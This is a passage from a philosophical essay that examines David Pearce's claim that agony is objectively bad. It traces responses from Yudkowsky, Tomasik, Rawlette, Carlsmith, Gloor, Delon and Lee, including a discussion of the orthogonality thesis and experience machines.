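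Yudkowsky, who had held a similar view until 2003, also had an explanation for why Pearce thought there was such a stage. He said that the felt desirability of happiness is how the brain's instruction to pursue something appears from the inside, so when Pearce imagines another mind understanding the feeling, he imagines it receiving the same instruction and obeying. Pearce asked whether this meant that a mind without motivation could never be blissful. He had heard that heroin produces bliss without desire, and he said that drugs acting on the brain's opioid system can do the same when its dopamine system is knocked out. Yudkowsky replied that the memory of the bliss still makes people want the drug again, and that a being incapable of any desire would also be incapable of happiness.

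Pearce's examples suggest that pleasure is more than an instruction to act. They don't refute Heathwood, since a heroin user who seeks nothing more may still be in favour of how she feels. But if someone can be in bliss without being moved to do anything, it is unclear why someone who merely understands another person's bliss should be moved. This is awkward for Pearce, whose view requires agony to be different and to move even people who aren't in agony themselves.

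Philosophers disagree about whether judging something bad necessarily motivates a person to avoid or prevent it. Internalists think it does, and externalists, including notsonewuser by his own account, think it doesn't. Pearce needs a very strong internalism, on which understanding agony would move every possible mind strongly enough to outweigh its other goals. To refute this, Yudkowsky needs only one possible mind that understands agony and doesn't care. He can argue this while agreeing that torture is bad, as he does. He thinks moral statements can be true, and that a universe of happiness is better than a universe of paperclips, but that some minds wouldn't care about this truth.

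The commenter shminux offered psychopaths as real examples of people who understand suffering and don't care. Pearce replied that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit. Someone else invented Cow Satan, who has virtually experienced being slaughtered, has studied cows' preferences for centuries and gives them no weight. Pearce said Cow Satan was impossible because the idea contained a hidden contradiction. In both replies, he treats indifference as proof that someone hasn't fully understood. This protects his claim from any counterexample, but it assumes that no one can fully understand suffering and be indifferent to it, which is the point in dispute.

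A commenter called pragmatist defended a realist position that doesn't need this premise. He argued that if harming cows is bad, anyone who aims to believe truths should believe that it is, and anyone who believes it should, other things being equal, not harm cows. He concluded that Larks was wrong to assume that rationality has no bearing on what to want. But pragmatist also rejected what he took to be Pearce's framing, that rationality requires giving equal weight to every perspective. His argument concerns what people should do, not what they would do if they knew more, so it allows for a paperclip maximiser that understands agony and ignores it, though such an agent would be acting wrongly.

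Pearce said that pragmatist had captured his point nicely, but he continued to claim that a fully informed Jane could not disregard the cow. He would do better to drop that claim, because moral realism doesn't require that the truth about agony move everyone who knows it. Larks pointed out that although rationality may require people to believe any moral facts there are, Pearce would still have to show that such facts exist and that the badness of a cow's pain is one of them.

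### Aliens and digital computers

Pearce told Joy that aliens could not have evolved with pleasure and pain swapped, but natural selection only partly explains why. It would eliminate animals that sought out injury, but not an animal that felt bliss when injured and ran away anyway. To rule out that animal, Pearce needs to show that agony causes avoidance by its nature. He thinks experience affects behaviour, since otherwise people couldn't talk about their experiences, but this alone doesn't show that agony must make animals flee.

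Even if Pearce is right about aliens, this shows only that they would hate their own agony. A cat presumably dislikes pain as much as a mouse does, and it still plays with the mouse. Aliens with the same pleasure-pain axis as ours could treat us the same way.

Pearce also told Joy that objective disvalue counts against the orthogonality thesis, which says that great intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. He said that paperclip maximisers and paperclip minimisers are equally conceivable because paperclips are neither good nor bad in themselves, but that suffering really is bad. But he doesn't think this would restrain a digital superintelligence, because he believes that digital computers can't use the quantum effects that unify a mind, and so can't feel. If they could feel, he says, his plans for abolishing suffering would have to change.

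If computers cannot feel, then by Pearce's own account they could not learn that suffering is bad, however intelligent they became. He calls them "invincibly ignorant" of it, and says that a digital superintelligence could fill the world with either bliss or misery without understanding what it was doing. He therefore accepts what the orthogonality thesis predicts about such machines. He avoids the thesis only by reserving the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for minds that can also explore experience from the inside. If "intelligence" just means skill at achieving goals, his digital machines fit the thesis. A superintelligence that could feel would be a real test, but Pearce would still have to show that understanding another's agony would make it care.

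Joy suggested that a superintelligent AI might work out for itself that it should eradicate suffering throughout the universe. Pearce replied that people can program AI to do either moral or immoral philosophy. He expects that unfeeling machines will soon argue for abolishing suffering more convincingly than he can, though he thinks they won't know what suffering is.

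## What do anti-realists and pluralists say against it?

Brian Tomasik also prioritizes suffering, and says Pearce's early writings helped inspire him, but he doesn't think suffering is objectively bad. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast with Pearce, he said he bases this priority on emotion. He has at times suffered intensely, he feels empathy when others do, and nothing seems more urgent to him than torture or an animal's death in a predator's jaws.

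Tomasik calls himself an emotivist, meaning he thinks moral statements express feelings rather than report facts. He compared them to swear words, which people use to show strong feelings or to stir them in others. "Suffering is bad" seems deeper to him than "I like ice cream", but he thinks this only reflects how people feel about moral statements. He rejects moral truths because the world is simpler without them, and he rejects mathematical truths for a similar reason. In his view, morality and mathematics are fictions that people construct and then reason within.

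### The debate between Pearce and Tomasik

Pearce said that anyone who could access his agony would appreciate that it is bad. Tomasik objected that its badness would still depend on a mind's judgement, even if that mind could merge with the whole universe and feel all its suffering at once. He added that "objective" value usually means value that doesn't depend on minds. Pearce replied, as he usually does, that minds are part of the physical world, and later said that someone's agony is as objective as the mass of an electron. Tomasik allowed that they might only be disagreeing about definitions.

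Pearce and Tomasik agree that agony is real and that it can't exist without minds. But Tomasik objects that badness depends on a mind's judgement as well as on the mind itself, and Pearce's reply that minds are physical doesn't address the judgement. Judgements are physical events in brains too, so badness could be physical and still depend on what minds judge, as rudeness does. Pearce therefore has to rely on his other claim, that the badness is in the feeling before anyone judges it.

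Pearce and Tomasik then argued about whether someone could feel another person's suffering and like it. Pearce said that a mirror-touch synaesthete who sees somebody stub a toe can't take pleasure in it. Tomasik answered that it depends on the wiring, because someone whose pleasure neurons were connected to another person's suffering neurons would call the suffering good. Pearce replied that this would be a failure of knowledge. That seems right, because someone who feels only pleasure hasn't learned what the suffering is like.

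Tomasik's next example was a psychopath who correctly predicts how others will behave but doesn't care about them. Pearce replied, much as he had on LessWrong, that the psychopath lacks an adequate theory of mind. Tomasik suggested that Pearce was counting the right motivation as part of accurate knowledge, in which case they were arguing about what "knowledge" means.

Earlier, the host, Lucas Perry, had asked about a mind devoted to maximising its own suffering. Pearce struggled to conceive of one. Tomasik said such a mind is impossible if "suffering" includes the desire to avoid it. But he added that a brain has several systems, and that people already override their discomfort when they go out in the cold. He thought someone could in principle build a brain whose motivational system acted to cause more pain in its hedonic system. Natural selection would eliminate such creatures, he said,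 which is why we don't see any. Pearce agreed, "very much so".

Pearce may have conceded more than he meant to by allowing that a creature could feel agony and still pursue it. If that is possible, feeling agony doesn't guarantee that a mind will try to prevent it, and merely understanding a stranger's agony is even less likely to ensure this. He can still maintain that the agony is bad, and say that the creature's life would be dreadful and its motivational system would be making it worse.

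Tomasik and Pearce also have a substantive disagreement about preferences. Tomasik cares more about how experiences feel, but he gives preferences some weight too. He thinks there is some reason to honour a deathbed wish even if nobody would feel any different. He would even give slight weight to a simple program's preference for flipping a bit back and forth, and significant weight to the same preference in a superintelligence. He regards these judgments as ultimately his choice. Pearce counts preferences only if they affect pleasure and pain. He argues that a hundred fans of a hundred football teams can't all get what they want, whereas technology could make all of them happier. This is a good practical reason to work on happiness, but it doesn't show that preferences have no weight of their own.

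Tomasik and Pearce also weigh animals differently. Tomasik gives more weight to more sophisticated minds. Pearce objected that a pilot whale, with its larger neocortex, might feel pain more intensely than a human without being more intelligent, and that its worst pain would then matter more. Pearce thinks the answer depends on facts about the whale, while Tomasik thinks it also depends partly on what he himself would care about after further thought.

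Pearce said he found subjectivism troubling. He knows that his support for Manchester United is arbitrary, and he asked whether wanting to reduce suffering is the same sort of thing. Tomasik said that metaphysically it is, although it feels very different. He added that he would ignore an objective moral truth that required him to torture squirrels, and that he couldn't think of anything that would change his mind about moral realism. Pearce was less sure of his own view. He worried that his theory was "disguised autobiography", because pain had played a larger part in his life than pleasure.

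### Where the word "bad" gets its meaning

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought the dispute between objectivists and subjectivists was verbal, and said he had never met anyone who understood what "the objectivity of values" meant. Sharon Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, replies that the dispute affects how people behave. She argues that realists have more reason to correct their bias in their own favour, because they think their judgements can be right or wrong by a standard independent of them. Tomasik's own example shows that an anti-realist can be unselfish too, though one example doesn't refute a claim about how realism tends to affect people.

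Hewitt now writes as Sharon Rawlette, and her view is the closest in academic philosophy to Pearce's. She argues that all unpleasant experiences share a felt quality that can be accurately described only as "badness", and that people get their concept of intrinsic badness from feeling it. In her example, a scientist listing every quality of human experience could describe colours and smells in neutral terms but would have to describe this quality as "bad". She concludes that it is a conceptual truth that such experiences are intrinsically bad.

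Pearce compares value with redness but doesn't explain why "bad" should refer to unpleasantness. Rawlette says it does because people learned the concept of badness from the feeling. She also thinks pleasure is intrinsically good by definition. In her view, "Is pleasure good?" still seems a sensible question because "good" often means good overall, and a pleasant drug can ruin someone's life. She thinks the question stops making sense once it is clearly about intrinsic goodness.

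Rawlette also argues that pain gives bystanders as much reason to act as it gives the sufferer, because the feeling of badness includes no reference to who should act. But a feeling with no such reference could equally give nobody a reason until someone cares about it.

### Does feeling pain tell us that it is bad?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith names Pearce and Rawlette as prominent advocates of roughly the following argument, which he thinks is a bad one:

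1. People have a special kind of access to the value of pleasure and pain, which they don't have to other supposed values.
2. This access escapes the doubts about knowledge that otherwise trouble moral realism.
3. People can therefore justifiably be realists, but only about the value of pleasure and pain.

Carlsmith grants that people are directly acquainted with their own experiences and that pleasure has a distinctive feel. But some realists think the goodness of pleasure is something extra, beyond the natural world, that doesn't cause anything. If so, he argues, goodness could attach to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, and everyone would still believe what they believe now. Being acquainted with pleasure wouldn't show us that it is good, because on this view pleasure is part of the natural world and its goodness isn't.

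Pearce seems to avoid this problem by treating value as a natural quality of experience, although Carlsmith finds his talk of an "inbuilt metric" ambiguous. But the problem is less pressing for any realist who thinks value is natural, whichever natural property they choose, so pain loses its special advantage. These realists still have to show which natural property "bad" refers to, and feeling pain doesn't settle that. Carlsmith found no account of this in Pearce. Rawlette has one, but her argument then depends on her definition, and nobody knows by direct acquaintance that a definition is true.

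Carlsmith also suspects that the dispute is verbal, since calling the dreadful feeling "badness" doesn't refute a nihilist. He thinks some of Pearce's comments are either confused or a kind of "foot-stamping" insistence on equating goodness with pleasure.

Andrew Lee's *Metaethical Experientialism* doesn't discuss Pearce, but it suggests a good reply. Lee thinks that someone who knows how extreme pain feels can know that it is bad without a theory of why the feeling makes it bad. Similarly, most people think that facts about atoms settle the facts about tables, even though philosophers disagree about why. If Lee is right, Pearce can know that a cluster headache is bad without first defining "bad". But the reply supports only part of Carlsmith's third step, because it gives no reason to think that pleasure and pain are the only things with value.

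Carlsmith has some sympathy for a different kind of realism, which he calls the "mystery view". If consciousness is beyond physics, it is hard to explain how people's physical mouths report it. Irreducible moral truths raise the same puzzle, so whatever solves one might solve the other. He doesn't think this would favour hedonism, since the solution could also apply to knowledge of other values.

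### What can introspection show?

Lukas Gloor, who defends moral anti-realism in a series of essays, thinks that hedonists read their own intuitions into pleasure. He is criticizing Rawlette and similar philosophers, and does not name Pearce. Gloor says that "pleasure is good" can mean that pleasure is unobjectionable and that people often come to want it, which hardly anyone denies. It can also mean that everyone should pursue as much pleasure as possible, and that no state without pleasure is desirable in itself. Gloor argues that introspection can't establish the second claim, because it is about how people should live, not just how pleasure feels.

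He uses himself as a counterexample. If only his own life were at stake, he would prefer a short, easy life to working hard for millions of happy years. He doesn't think his pleasures feel different from a hedonist's. He also suspects that some hedonists are attracted to hedonism because they already believe in moral realism and want a theory simple enough for everyone to agree on.

A hedonist could say that Gloor is mistaken about what is good for him, but she would need an argument that didn't rely on her own intuition. Pearce has another reply. He doesn't think people must always pursue more pleasure, and Gloor's example is much less convincing for pain, since few people would choose years of agony for the sake of an easy life. Gloor's objection therefore weakens Pearce's claim about agony less than it weakens his claim that only hedonic tone matters.

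In *Strangers to ourselves*, the philosopher Nicolas Delon challenges the claim that suffering is bad in itself. He focuses on Friedrich Nietzsche, who denied this, and his disagreement with Derek Parfit, who held that all suffering is bad both for the sufferer and impersonally. Delon's main target is the idea that people can learn this by introspection. He criticises several philosophers who rely on that idea, though he doesn't name Pearce. On Delon's reading, Nietzsche thought that an episode of suffering is valuable if it becomes part of a compelling story of achievement that required someone to overcome resistance. The suffering would then be part of the achievement, rather than just something regrettable that it required.

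Delon himself argues more cautiously that people can't know whether suffering is intrinsically bad. Evolution and culture may have produced the belief that it is, whether or not the belief is true, and he thinks introspection is too unreliable to justify it. People confuse mild pains with itches, and they say "ouch" before a bumped knee has begun to hurt. They also sincerely give false explanations of their own choices and feelings, and can't tell when they are doing so. In some cultures people learn to enjoy the burn of chilli peppers.

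The chilli example fits Pearce's view fairly well, since someone who enjoys the burn may no longer find it unpleasant. Mistakes about mild pains don't show that people in agony could be mistaken about how it feels. Delon could accept this, because he also argues that the judgement that pain is bad is an interpretation, and that we can't learn by introspection whether it is true. Lee answers that his claim is about what follows from how pain feels, so it doesn't require introspection to be infallible. But Delon can still ask how anyone knows that badness follows from the feeling.

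Nietzsche's account also fits some sufferers better than others. A mountaineer may be glad of the hardship that made her climb an achievement, but a fish on a hook can't find that kind of meaning in its pain. Nietzsche wrote that people of deep feeling pity animals because animals suffer without being able to make sense of it. Even the mountaineer's pain could be bad in itself while the climb as a whole was good.

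### Could other things matter too?

A value pluralist can agree with everything Pearce says about the cluster headache and still think that friendship, knowledge and freedom have intrinsic value. Even if attending to a headache shows that agony is intrinsically bad, it can't establish that only hedonic tone has intrinsic value, because that claim is about everything else as well.

Pearce also says that nothing would matter in a world without feeling. Many pluralists would agree, but it doesn't follow that only feelings matter. Friendship might be valuable only between beings who can feel, even if its value doesn't consist entirely in their feelings. A hedonist might answer that anything good in itself should be good on its own, and that a friendship between two unfeeling robots seems worthless. The pluralist has to say that friendship's value is conditional on the capacity to feel, which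 some hedonists find hard to make sense of.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument for pluralism. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

Carlsmith's version of the experience machine adds a kidnapping. Phoebe, a physicist, loves her family and has signed a statement refusing to enter such a machine. Her neighbour Allan has become convinced that only pleasure and pain matter. He drugs her, puts her in a machine where she will have more pleasure and less pain, and leaves her family with an unconscious robot they can't tell from her. Wendell, who sees it all from across the street, thinks Allan has wronged her. It bothers him that Phoebe now believes false physics and loves people who don't exist, but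 it bothers him more that Allan ignored her refusal.

Rawlette replies that people have good hedonistic reasons to stay out of experience machines. Someone in an experience machine can't help others or see dangers coming, and has to trust its operator to fix it if it breaks. If the machine were perfectly safe and looked after everyone better than they could look after themselves, people outside would have little useful left to do, and she thinks plugging in would then seem much less crazy. This may explain some of the reluctance, but not why Wendell still objects when he knows that Phoebe's machine works.

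Pearce's programme avoids the choice in practice. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that raising people's usual level of happiness wouldn't require them to give up their existing values, so Phoebe could keep her family and her physics and enjoy them more. He also said that nobody should make others suffer against their will, and that people should be able to choose whether to keep the capacity to suffer. But if only hedonic tone matters in itself, Phoebe's refusal matters only because of its effects. Pearce also puts reducing suffering first, and Allan's machine reduces hers. He could object that allowing such kidnappings would frighten people and cause more suffering overall, but this isn't Wendell's objection.

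The thought experiment is much less awkward for Pearce if the machine produces agony. Hardly anyone would say that a lifetime of torture was acceptable because the torturer was simulated. A pluralist would also call it bad, and might add that the deception made it slightly worse. The example supports the view that agony is terrible wherever it occurs, which pluralists already accept.

### Realism about pain only

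Lee develops a position between Pearce's and Tomasik's. He argues that at least some facts about which experiences are good or bad follow from facts about how they feel. For anyone who doubts this, he recommends heating a skillet for three minutes, pressing a hand against it and asking whether the experience is bad. He admits he may have nothing to say to someone who still isn't convinced.

He doesn't equate badness with unpleasantness, and he rejects Rawlette's claim that pain is bad by definition. He thinks nihilists who say that pain isn't bad are wrong, but he doesn't think they are talking nonsense. His view also allows things other than experiences to have value. He finds it attractive to be a realist about the value of experiences and a subjectivist about other values. Headaches could then be objectively bad, as Pearce holds, and deathbed wishes could matter because people value them,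 as Tomasik holds.

Philosophers have defended the possibility of perfectly rational people with bizarre moral views, such as that killing for fun is permissible. Lee knows of nobody who has defended the possibility of a perfectly rational person who feels pain as others do and concludes from how it feels that pain is good. He thinks this is because knowing how pain feels already puts someone in a position to know that it is bad. A critic could answer that people find such a person hard to imagine because they all hate pain.

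Lee's reply to the view that pain is bad because people dislike it is more troublesome for Pearce. Lee argues that if people dislike pain because it hurts, the hurting still explains the badness. He says the way pain feels can explain why it is bad even if pain hurts because people dislike it. But the badness would then depend on an attitude, and Lee concedes that it might be indeterminate whether this version counts as realism, so Pearce has to rule it out.

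Lee also takes no position on whether the badness of an experience gives anyone a reason to prevent it. Someone who accepts his view could therefore agree that a stranger's cluster headache is objectively bad and still ask why she should do anything about it.
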